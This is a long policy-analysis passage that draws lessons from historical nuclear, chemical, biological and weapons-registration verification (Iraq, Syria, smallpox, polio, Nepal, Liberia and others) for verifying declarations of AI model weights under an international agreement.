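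The IAEA used these records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. Enrichment divides natural uranium, which is about 0.711% uranium-235, into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder called tails. The uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one or the other. If the product is 90% uranium-235 and the tails are w%, then

product = feed × (0.711 − w)/(90 − w)

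For 100 tonnes of feed and tails of 0.30%, this gives 458 kilograms of product. If the tails are really 0.28%, it gives 480 kilograms. A small error in measuring the tails can therefore overstate or understate the product by 22 kilograms, which is most of what a simple bomb needs.

The first calculations for the South African plant showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors examined years of operating records and measured the tails again, and in 1993 the IAEA reported that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. Records of the dismantling were also consistent with the return of the uranium from the weapons. South Africa was no longer trying to hide how much it had produced, and the IAEA found that independent records, physical measurements and the declaration agreed within the method's margin of error, though this did not prove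 that every gram was accounted for.

### Material balance and its margin of error

Inspectors use the same principle, that material can't vanish, at any plant that handles uranium or plutonium. They calculate

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and known losses − measured closing stock

A positive result means the measured stock is smaller than the records imply. Theft could explain the gap, but so could measurement error or material stuck in pipes.

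In 1996, the United States published such an account for its own plutonium, covering 1944 to 1994, in the Department of Energy's *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*.

| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 |
| Used in wartime and in tests | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 |
| Consumed in reactors, decayed or transferred | −2.4 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Stock that the records imply | 102.3 |
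| Measured stock | 99.5 |
| Unexplained difference | 2.8 |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, so the 2.8-tonne difference would be enough for 350, though it is only 2.5% of all the plutonium the country had acquired. The department attributed the difference mainly to poor early measurements, plutonium left in equipment, and calculations that overstated how much the reactors had made. None of this points to theft, but no one can rule it out from the account alone. If another state had reported the same figures, a suspicious inspector could not have ruled out a large secret arsenal.

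Better instruments reduce measurement error, but the error grows with the size of the plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. An inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should raise the alarm when more than 1.645 × 80 ≈ 132 kilograms appear to be missing. A theft would have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm only if it reached about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. More frequent balances help, as do seals and cameras, which detect the removal itself.

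### Asking for more than the material

Iraq had shown that the IAEA could account for all of a state's declared material and still miss a weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must also declare, among other things, its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, the use of every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. To hide a programme, a state would have to keep it consistent with all of these declarations and with the satellite images and trade records that the IAEA obtains elsewhere.

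Inspectors also get wider access. They can usually visit a place covered by the protocol with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, and can ask to take samples at places the state hasn't declared. They still can't search anywhere at will, and the state can take steps to protect commercial secrets.

The Additional Protocol affects what the IAEA can report in its annual findings. For a state with ordinary safeguards alone, the IAEA reports at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can report that *all* material remained in peaceful use. More than 130 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and the states that arouse the most suspicion can stay out or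 stop cooperating, as Iran did when it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

### What carries over to model weights

A verifier can't use material balance to count copies of a model's weights, because copying leaves the original file unchanged, so comparing the file before and after would not reveal the new copy. The method works for plutonium because removing a kilogram leaves the store a kilogram lighter, which the verifier could detect by weighing the plutonium before and after.

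The tools for tracking missiles are also much less useful for AI models. A serial number distinguishes one missile from another of the same type, but exact copies of a file are identical, so an identifier calculated from the contents can show which model a file holds but not how many copies exist. Notices of movement gave satellites time to watch a missile leave its factory, but satellites cannot see weights cross a border over a network. Weights also do not age as plutonium does, so a copy made last year may be identical to one made yesterday, and anyone can change the date on a file.

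The focus on production does carry over to AI. South Africa's enrichment plant left a record of what it had consumed, and a training run uses chip time that the developer can't use for anything else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who propose a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, accordingly focus on limiting the scale of training and tracking the chips. Comparing the computation available with the computation accounted for would involve a margin of error. If that margin were 2.5% of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, it would be large enough to hide the training of the trillion-parameter model described earlier. The comparison could suggest that a model was missing from the declaration, but it couldn't show how many copies existed.

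South Africa's government had kept useful records, but North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence. An AI agreement should therefore require developers to preserve training logs, storage records and transfer records from the day negotiations begin, because a developer that deletes them before verification starts may leave nothing to reconstruct. Iraq's lesson about access matters even more for AI, since a hidden model needs no building of its own. The verifier would need the right to visit undeclared places, question staff and seek records from suppliers, as well as a stated method for choosing where to look.

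Governments should also plan for a party to stop cooperating. When Russia stopped sending data, the United States could still use satellites to help judge whether there were large violations. A verifier shut out of an AI company might also use satellites to spot new construction at its data centres, but it could no longer tell which models were running inside. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also draw on past cooperation, and caution that the available methods for verifying AI commitments vary in maturity.

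Nuclear inspectors have always had to accept that people can copy the knowledge of how to build a bomb. South Africa's engineers remembered their designs after the government shredded the papers. Inspectors could accept this because a design is useless without uranium or plutonium. Similarly, parties to an AI agreement could accept some doubt about stored copies of models if the verifier controlled the chips needed to use them. This would work fairly well for a pause on large training runs or mass deployment, which need thousands of chips, but badly for decommissioning, because a surviving copy needs few chips to run.

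## Chemical and biological weapons: declarations that had to be corrected

Uranium and plutonium are hard to make and leave lasting traces, so nuclear inspectors could often check a declaration by measurement. Chemical and biological weapons are made with ingredients and equipment that ordinary factories and hospitals also use, and a government can burn or bury the weapons without leaving much to measure. Iraq, Libya and Syria each declared such weapons to inspectors but left some out.

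The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so most experience of checking biological declarations comes from Iraq, where the UN Security Council imposed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War.

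### Iraq: destroyed before anyone had counted

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. They also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declaration and supervise the weapons' destruction. Iraq declared large stocks of mustard gas and nerve agents and said it had no biological weapons.

Iraq had kept back part of its arsenal. That summer, when the inspections proved more intrusive than it had expected, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. It admitted this in March 1992 but could produce few records, so UNSCOM had to establish how much Iraq had made and how much of that it had destroyed. Iraq called its later accounts "full, final and complete" disclosures, but repeatedly had to replace them.

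UNSCOM uncovered the biological programme by following purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so at that rate the imports would have lasted

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

although growth medium spoils within a few years. Iraq couldn't show what had happened to about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but denied having put them into weapons.

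Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, Iraq led UNSCOM to more than half a million pages of documents in boxes on a chicken farm, and blamed him for hiding them. Iraq also admitted filling about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, four years and four months after it had denied having any, and making tonnes of the nerve agent VX.

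Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons on his orders. He turned out to be largely right. But UNSCOM had heard many false statements from Iraqi officials, and it had no count from 1991 to check his claim against.

Because the count was missing, inspectors also couldn't interpret later discoveries. In 1998 an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a record of the chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it away, and UN inspectors didn't get it until late 2002. Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500 bombs, but the document recorded about 13,000. Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that the other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The document didn't show that any of them still existed. Iraq might have destroyed them in 1991, or one of the figures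 might have been wrong.

Anthrax raised the same difficulty. Iraq declared 8,500 litres and said it had destroyed all of it in 1991, but UNSCOM calculated that the missing growth medium could have yielded about three times as much. In early 2003 Iraq dug up the remains of its biological bombs and proposed testing the soil where it had poured the anthrax away. The tests could confirm that anthrax had been there, but couldn't reliably show how much.

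After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that could go anywhere in the country and question detained officials, searched for the missing weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production, and it found no stocks of biological weapons. American troops found about 5,000 corroded chemical shells, rockets and bombs between 2004 and 2011, but these dated from before 1991. Iraqi scientists reportedly told American investigators that they had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too frightened of him to admit it.

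Nobody seriously disputed the fate of the weapons that UNSCOM had counted before they were destroyed, which included some 38,000 munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The doubts that helped justify the 2003 war were mostly about items that Iraq had destroyed on its own.

An AI developer could put itself in Iraq's position by deleting an undeclared model in a panic on the day an agreement is announced. Even if it told the truth about the deletion, it might be unable to prove which model it had deleted or that no copy survived. An agreement should therefore forbid parties from destroying anything in scope until the verifier has identified and recorded it.

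### Libya: the shells that nobody mentioned

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. In March 2004 Libya declared about 23 tonnes of mustard agent, roughly 1,300 tonnes of precursor chemicals for making such agents, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors watched bulldozers crush the bombs. Libya had destroyed about half of the mustard agent by February 2011, when a breakdown at the plant and then the uprising against Gaddafi stopped the work.

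In November 2011, seven years and eight months after Libya's first declaration, the country's new authorities declared more mustard agent, including several hundred artillery shells filled with it. OPCW inspectors had visited Libya's declared sites during those years without learning of the shells. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, by which time the shells were in the same desert depot as the mustard agent declared earlier.

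The undeclared agent was a small fraction of the total by weight. But every munition on Libya's original list was empty, so the list omitted the only ones that were ready to fire. It is still unclear whether Gaddafi's government withheld them deliberately or an army depot overlooked them.

### Syria: twelve years of amendments

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

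From 2014 the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team compared Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons with samples, interviews and documents. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times, often after the team found something the previous version didn't account for. The OPCW reported 26 outstanding issues over the years and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The United Nations reported that at one stage the OPCW could not arrange a 25th round of consultations with Syria.

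Stronger evidence came in 2020, when OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. That meant Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again, as the blog Al-Bab (2025) points out. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, reveal where it had made and stored those used in the attacks, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

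The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In August 2025 inspectors sampled rotting buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. Samples taken from the barrels in January 2026 contained a second agent. The Syrian authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents in the first months of 2026, and inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the programme.

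In May 2026, more than twelve and a half years after Syria joined the convention, a team visited several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) gives Syria's own count as 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013.

Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the finds, as Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports. In August, inspectors confirmed that the stocks matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to an automatic transcript of the Security Council meeting *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026).

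Iraq destroyed some of its weapons in 1991 before inspectors could verify them. Syria has a stronger reason to move quickly, because some of its old munitions may be too dangerous to transport. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) allows faster destruction on site in exceptional cases, but the plans must still provide for verification and preserve evidence of past attacks.

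The declaration is still incomplete. All 19 issues were open in late May, before the latest amendment, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW. In early November inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. The OPCW has begun a new inventory of every site, munition and piece of equipment in the programme (OPCW, 2026), which amounts to starting the declaration again.

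A budget shortfall may slow this work. In late 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. Its head told staff that operations, including deployments to Syria, would pause in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

Russia, which backed Assad, told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had spent more than ten years dragging the matter out for political reasons. The weapons found in May make that hard to believe, although they don't prove that each open issue involves a hidden weapon.

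### Telling concealment from poor records

A declaration can be incomplete because a country lied or because it made a mistake, and Iraq did both. It deliberately hid its biological programme, and its army, which had fought two wars in a decade, lost track of thousands of shells. Inspectors who had caught Iraq lying about the programme had little reason to believe that it had simply lost the shells.

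The direction of the errors is one clue to whether they were deliberate. Careless records should contain errors in both directions, including some that overstate the arsenal, such as items listed twice or kept on the books after their destruction. If nearly all the errors understate the arsenal, and the missing items are the most useful ones, the omissions were probably deliberate. Timing is another clue, because a state making an honest declaration would presumably find some of the gaps before inspectors did. Iraq admitted producing biological agents only after UNSCOM had traced its imports.

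These clues work less well after a change of government. Syria's foreign minister said in October the country had handed over more than 100,000 documents but that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed other records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. That leaves the present government with poor records. It can show good faith by opening sites and letting inspectors question people, but it can't declare what it doesn't know about. A company that buys an AI laboratory could face the same problem.

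The gap in Iraq's declarations came to light only through suppliers' records and then a defector, and the gap in Libya's only after a revolution. Samples and an investigation of two attacks showed that Syria's declaration was false, but inspectors found the weapons only after Assad had fled. None of the three gaps came to light through more careful checks of the declared items. Supplier records are the most useful of these sources for a verifier to plan around, because the suspect doesn't control them and they don't depend on anyone changing sides.

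### The inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections to find undeclared weapons. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

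The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country. It must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives. It can dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected, but must let the team inside within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree. The state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting the team to a random selection of rooms. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way.

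No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. To request one, a government has to accuse another in front of the whole organisation and probably reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent and may request an inspection in return. The accused state also has several days to remove evidence, so inspectors could find nothing even if the accusation is true.

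Governments have usually had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, but it invited the OPCW to take samples in England rather than demand an inspection in Russia. In Syria, a special 2013 decision already allowed inspectors to visit sites that other members named. The right to challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much, and each year without a request makes a first request a more dramatic step.

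The timetable works for drums of chemicals, which have to leave by road. A developer with 108 hours could send a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link about 240 times, and inspectors at the gate would see nothing. The right to log off computers, which is harmless in a search for nerve gas, would defeat an inspection for AI models. An AI agreement would need much shorter notice and a way to freeze storage and network records as soon as notice arrives. It should also let the verifier choose some undeclared sites at random, so that a visit does not imply an accusation.

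### Making it worthwhile to correct a declaration

For its first several years as a member, Syria could amend its declaration with almost no penalty. It could leave weapons out, wait to see what inspectors found, and then declare only that. Member states finally penalized Syria in 2021 by suspending its voting rights, but its government was fighting for survival with Russian support and evidently didn't care enough about the vote to make a full declaration.

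A harsh penalty for late corrections can also backfire, as in the earlier example of a company that discovers a forgotten copy of a model, gains 20 if the copy goes undetected and has a 60% chance of being caught. That example assumed that the company couldn't wait and confess at the last moment. Suppose that it always gets some warning, such as a question from an inspector, and that every correction carries the same penalty c. Confessing now costs c, while waiting costs on average

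0.6 × c − 0.4 × 20 = 0.6c − 8

which is always less. A single penalty for late corrections therefore rewards waiting, however high or low it is. The verifier has to charge more for a correction that follows its own questions than for one that arrives unprompted. If a prompted correction costs 50, waiting costs 22 on average, and the company does better to come forward at once as long as an unprompted correction costs less than 22. A company that plans to hide a model from the start and confess when questioned would face the same expected loss of 22, so it would have no reason to try.

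The numbers are invented. The verifier would often have trouble proving that a company knew it was under suspicion, and allowing penalty-free corrections for a fixed period after the first declaration would avoid some disputes over this.

The OPCW's treatment of Syria in 2026 was more generous. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to recover its rights only after meeting all the demands made in 2020. In November 2025 the member states let the Executive Council take partial progress into account, and in July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights, including its vote, while the corrected declaration was still incomplete. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) notes that on the same day the council approved inspection arrangements for the two new storage sites and a plan for verifying destruction. Individuals accused of involvement in the old programme still face court, and Syria says it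 has 18 suspects in custody, including senior officers.

This was a reasonable bargain with people who had overthrown the government that lied, but it would be a poor precedent for a company that had only replaced its chief executive, because the same owners might still profit from the hidden model. If such a company corrects its declaration late, it should provide the model and the records of its training, storage and use. The verifier should then search for other models that went missing in the same way.

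## Disarmament with many holders: virus collections and armed groups

In Iraq, Libya and Syria, inspectors could question one government. Dangerous viruses are held by many unconnected laboratories, and each side in a civil war has its own fighters and guns, so anyone compiling a register has to rely on answers from many holders. Laboratories have mostly left samples off their lists through neglect. Armed groups had reasons to hide weapons and to register people who had never fought.

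### Smallpox: from 75 laboratories to two

The World Health Organization (WHO) began looking for stocks of smallpox virus in 1975, when the disease was close to extinction. It wrote to 181 governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched decades of published papers for anyone else who had worked with the virus. All but five governments replied. WHO counted 75 laboratories with the virus, including one in China, whose government hadn't replied.

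The true number was somewhat higher. Virologists in several laboratories told WHO in good faith that they had no smallpox virus and later found some. The survey also couldn't reach people outside laboratories. In northern China, practitioners of an old form of inoculation kept live virus in sealed jars with honey and caused outbreaks in the 1960s, years after the last reported cases there. WHO heard about them in 1984.

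WHO asked the laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to Atlanta or Moscow. Most had kept the virus only to compare it with suspicious samples, and 57 had complied by July 1977. In 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died, which led some of the others to comply sooner. By the end of 1979, five of the last eight European holders had given up their stocks. South Africa's health ministry dropped its objections after scientists copied the virus's whole genome as harmless fragments of DNA.

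By the end of 1983 only two official repositories of smallpox virus remained, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow, whose collection later moved to Siberia. WHO recommended in 1996 that they destroy their stocks by June 1999, but both still hold them, under inspections managed by WHO. Official status also didn't guarantee openness. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after he left for the United States that the Soviet Union had secretly made the virus for weapons by the tonne.

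### Twelve cardboard boxes

On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health because his laboratory was moving. He found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that CDC tests confirmed smallpox DNA. Virus from two of the vials could still grow.

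The agency's own review, FDA (2016), dates the vials to between 1946 and 1964. The building was built in 1968, so somebody had moved them there. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and no one was responsible for all of its contents. The FDA did not make a complete inventory in 1980, when WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when the United States introduced its programme for controlling dangerous germs. The United States, which hosted one of the official repositories, therefore also had an unofficial one for more than thirty years after the number of official repositories fell to two.

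After the discovery, the FDA searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing. It now makes a named person responsible for each storage unit and requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy their dangerous samples. An AI developer could adopt the same rules for storage accounts, which often remain after the researchers who opened them have left.

### Polio: asking everyone who might have it

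Poliovirus was once so common that a stool sample collected for another purpose may contain it. In *Containment of poliovirus and global certification*, Dowdle (2004) expected the search for the virus to cover several hundred times as many laboratories as the smallpox survey.

In October 2002 the United States wrote to 32,429 laboratories and institutions to find out which ones held wild poliovirus. According to CDC's *National Laboratory Inventory for Global Poliovirus Containment*, all 5,585 of those considered more likely to hold it replied, as did 24,206 of the 26,844 considered least likely, which were mostly small clinical laboratories. The inventory listed 122 institutions with material that contained or might contain the virus. None of them was in the least likely group, so officials stopped following up with the 2,638 that hadn't replied.

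That was a sound decision if the silent laboratories resembled the ones that replied. When a search of n places finds nothing, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Here that gives

3/24,206 × 2,638 ≈ 0.33

or at most about a third of one laboratory. The calculation would be worthless for AI developers, because a company that ignores the verifier's letter is more likely to be hiding something than one that replies.

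Officials also searched ten years of scientific papers for laboratories they had failed to ask. They found six, none of which stored the virus. The search was a good test of whether the mailing list was complete, but it couldn't show whether the laboratories on the list had answered correctly.

The survey had covered only wild poliovirus and hadn't recorded which of the three types each laboratory held. After WHO's eradication programme retired the type 2 vaccine in 2016, the type 2 vaccine virus needed containment as well. The old inventory couldn't show who had it, so the United States ran a new survey. An AI register that recorded only whether each model was above or below today's threshold would have the same defect as soon as the threshold moved.

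*Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities* (Ottendorfer, Vander Kelen and colleagues, 2025) describes the later American inventory, in which some facilities also misdescribed their holdings. When officials asked for the exact names of strains reported as type 1 vaccine virus, five of 14 facilities turned out to have wild virus. Even so, the number of facilities with wild or vaccine-derived type 2 virus fell from 35 to eight between 2017 and 2024.

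*Towards an effective poliovirus laboratory containment strategy in Nigeria* cites a count of 532 poliovirus holders among 227,209 facilities in 154 countries, or about one in 430. *Progress Toward Containment of Poliovirus Type 2* (2017) reported complete type 2 inventories in all 194 WHO member countries. *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* (Moffett, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2019) reported that some regions had found more holders because of earlier underreporting. Between 2016 and August 2019 the number of facilities that wanted to keep type 2 virus fell from about 100 to 74, partly because many managers decided that the safety requirements weren't worth the trouble.

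An inventory also goes out of date. According to *Towards an effective poliovirus laboratory containment strategy in Nigeria*, Nigeria surveyed 20,638 facilities in 2015, found 30 laboratories with material that contained or might contain poliovirus, and destroyed all of it. A follow-up survey by Bassey, Braka and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution pattern of poliovirus potentially infectious materials*, found 12 more laboratories with such material. A third of them had reported none in the first survey and had acquired it since.

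### Rinderpest: comparing two sets of answers

Rinderpest, a cattle plague, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared it gone in 2011. That same year, researchers sent questionnaires to 192 national veterinary authorities and 126 laboratories, and asked them to forward the questionnaires to any other laboratory that might have the virus (Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues, *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, 2013). Replies came from 100 countries, and other sources raised the coverage to 150. The researchers identified 44 laboratories with the virus in 35 countries and estimated that 41 countries had it, with a plausible range of 37 to 47.

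The authorities and the laboratories answered separately, so their answers could be compared. Fourteen authorities claimed to have a complete and current inventory of the virus in their countries, but six of them left out virus types that their own laboratories had reported. Of the 23 laboratories that said whether they had given their authority a list of what they held, only nine had done so. A verifier of an AI agreement could make the same comparison inside a company by asking head office for a list and then asking each research team.

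WOAH's members have had to report their holdings of rinderpest virus every year since 2013. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2021 only 14 institutes in 12 countries were still known to hold the virus. Several of the directors contacted for the paper didn't know exactly what was in their own collections. Of the six institutes without international approval to hold the virus, two had no plans to destroy or transfer it. In some approved facilities, the number of vials of the same sample changed from one annual report to the next. WOAH (2018) thought this was probably because staff had looked more closely before destroying some.

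Some rinderpest virus was stored in vials labelled as another virus. Budke and colleagues describe an institute that analysed its samples of a related goat disease and found rinderpest in one. The contamination probably dated from the late 1990s, when staff were handling both viruses. Smallpox was also misidentified in the 1960s and 1970s, when Dutch and Soviet laboratories reported a "whitepox" virus from monkeys and other animals. The reports seemed to threaten the whole eradication effort until DNA tests showed that the virus was smallpox, almost certainly from the laboratories' own stocks. In both cases, the mistake was found by testing the samples, and a questionnaire or a careful reading of labels would have missed it.

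### How far a virus sample resembles a weights file

A weights file is more like a vial of virus than a missile or plutonium. A laboratory can grow more virus from a small part of a sample, so a full vial in the freezer is no evidence that it is the only one. Samples are small, keep for decades and are easy to forget. Both viruses and models come in weakened or altered versions, and the holder may not know which version it has.

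Both also raise the question of what counts as a copy. The rinderpest rules cover a complete DNA copy of the genome even if no virus is present, but not fragments that can't become part of a working virus. Since 2015, FAO and WOAH have helped laboratories sequence their samples before destroying them, and have expected them to publish the results. This preserves the scientific information, but also instructions for rebuilding the virus. Similarly, a developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps the training data and code could rebuild the model, although it would have to pay for the whole training run again.

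Model weights are easier to move than a virus, and backup systems copy them automatically. Weights are also easier to search for, because a company can run a program that lists every very large file on its network, while searching a freezer requires opening the boxes. The program would miss an unplugged drive left in a cupboard, much as every inventory missed the smallpox vials until the laboratory moved.

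The comparison is weakest on motive. Most virologists had no further use for smallpox virus by the late 1970s, while a frontier model may be its owner's most valuable asset. The high response rates to the virus surveys are therefore a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. The errors in the responses are more useful, because they show how much a verifier should expect honest holders to get wrong.

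### Nepal: 32,000 names and 3,475 weapons

A ten-year war between Nepal's government and Maoist rebels ended in November 2006. The rebels moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones, and in early 2007 the UN Mission in Nepal registered the fighters and their weapons.

Registration was quick. Staff photographed each fighter, recorded brief details without checking them, and issued an identity card with a bar code, according to a UN statement on RAOnline, a website that reposts documents about Nepal. The Maoists registered 3,475 weapons. UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal* reports that 2,855 of them were in storage, under cameras and a 24-hour watch by UN monitors. The Maoists kept the rest, 524 to guard the camps and 96 to protect their leaders.

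In the second stage, UN staff interviewed the fighters one at a time. Fighters qualified if they had joined before a ceasefire code of conduct in late May 2006 and were at least 18 by then. The mission's final figures, also on RAOnline, fit with those in Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* as follows.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Registered in the first stage | 31,318 |
| Presented for the first time in the second stage | 932 |
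| **Total** | **32,250** |
| Verified | 19,602 |
| Did not come to the interview | 8,640 |
| Under 18 in May 2006 | 2,973 |
| Recruited too late | 1,035 |

Nearly two-fifths of the names failed verification. The largest group never came to an interview. RAOnline quotes Ian Martin, who led the mission, as saying that it had little information about where they had gone. UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms* describes reports that the Maoists still had fighters and guns outside the camps. The list may therefore have included thousands of people who didn't belong on it while missing some who did.

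Even the figure of 19,602 came into doubt. In a video that became public in May 2009, the Maoist leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, told his fighters that their real strength had been 7,000 to 8,000. He said that the party had ended up with about 20,000 by claiming 35,000, and that an honest claim would have been cut to about 4,000. The mission defended its work, and Dahal may have been exaggerating to please his audience. But the interviewers had no independent list of the rebel army, so they could check a person's age and date of joining much more easily than whether he had ever fought.

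Dahal's reasoning would apply to any AI agreement that required each party to give up a proportion of what it declared. Suppose developers agree to delete half their registered models. A company with four strong models registers them along with eight old, unused checkpoints. It then deletes six of the old checkpoints, which meets its obligation, and keeps all four strong models. If the agreement instead required developers to delete every model above a set level of capability, registering the old checkpoints would not help the company.

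### Liberia: three or four people for every gun

Liberia's second civil war ended in August 2003. The factions never gave the UN reliable lists of their fighters. Planners expected about 38,000 fighters, but about 103,000 people eventually entered the disarmament programme. They handed in about 28,000 weapons.

The entry rules account for much of the difference. An adult could qualify by handing in a gun or 150 rounds of ammunition, and women and children attached to the armed groups needed neither. Adults received $300 in two payments, a large sum in a ruined economy, followed by training or schooling. People handed in about 6.5 million rounds, enough to qualify some 43,000 people without any guns. Some commanders gave ammunition to civilians in return for part of the payment.

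The first site, near Monrovia, opened in December 2003 and was soon overwhelmed. Fighters rioted over the payments, and the UN suspended the programme until April. When registrations were heading for nearly three times the estimate, the UN should have tightened the rules before paying out more money, even though the estimate may have been too low.

Stricter rules would have done harm too. Earlier programmes elsewhere had demanded a gun from everyone and so turned away women and girls whom armed groups had used as cooks, porters or captives. The UN had good reason to admit them, but it made a mistake by offering the same cash payment for ammunition, which was easy to share out.

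Models are even easier to multiply than ammunition. If governments paid developers for each model they gave up, a company could make a new one in an afternoon by training an old one slightly further. Any compensation should depend on measured capability and cover only models that existed before talks began. Nepal applied a similar rule to recruits, with a cut-off date months before registration opened. To apply such a date to models, the verifier would need training records as well as file dates.

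### Northern Ireland: the inventory nobody published

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 left the disarmament of Northern Ireland's paramilitary groups to an independent commission led by the retired Canadian general John de Chastelain. Its members watched groups put their weapons beyond use and recorded what they saw in a confidential inventory. In September 2005 the commission reported that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had disposed of all its arms. It based this conclusion partly on estimates from the British and Irish security services, which were consistent with the inventory.

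The commission could check its count against independent estimates, which the UN had lacked in Nepal. But when an estimate is a range, a count can be "consistent" with it and still miss weapons. If the security services had estimated that the IRA had between 900 and 1,100 rifles, and the commission had counted 950, the IRA could still have had 150 left. The estimators can also disagree. In early 2006 the commission said that security sources in Northern Ireland had told it the IRA had kept some weapons, but that Irish police had told it they had no such intelligence. The commission stood by its conclusion.

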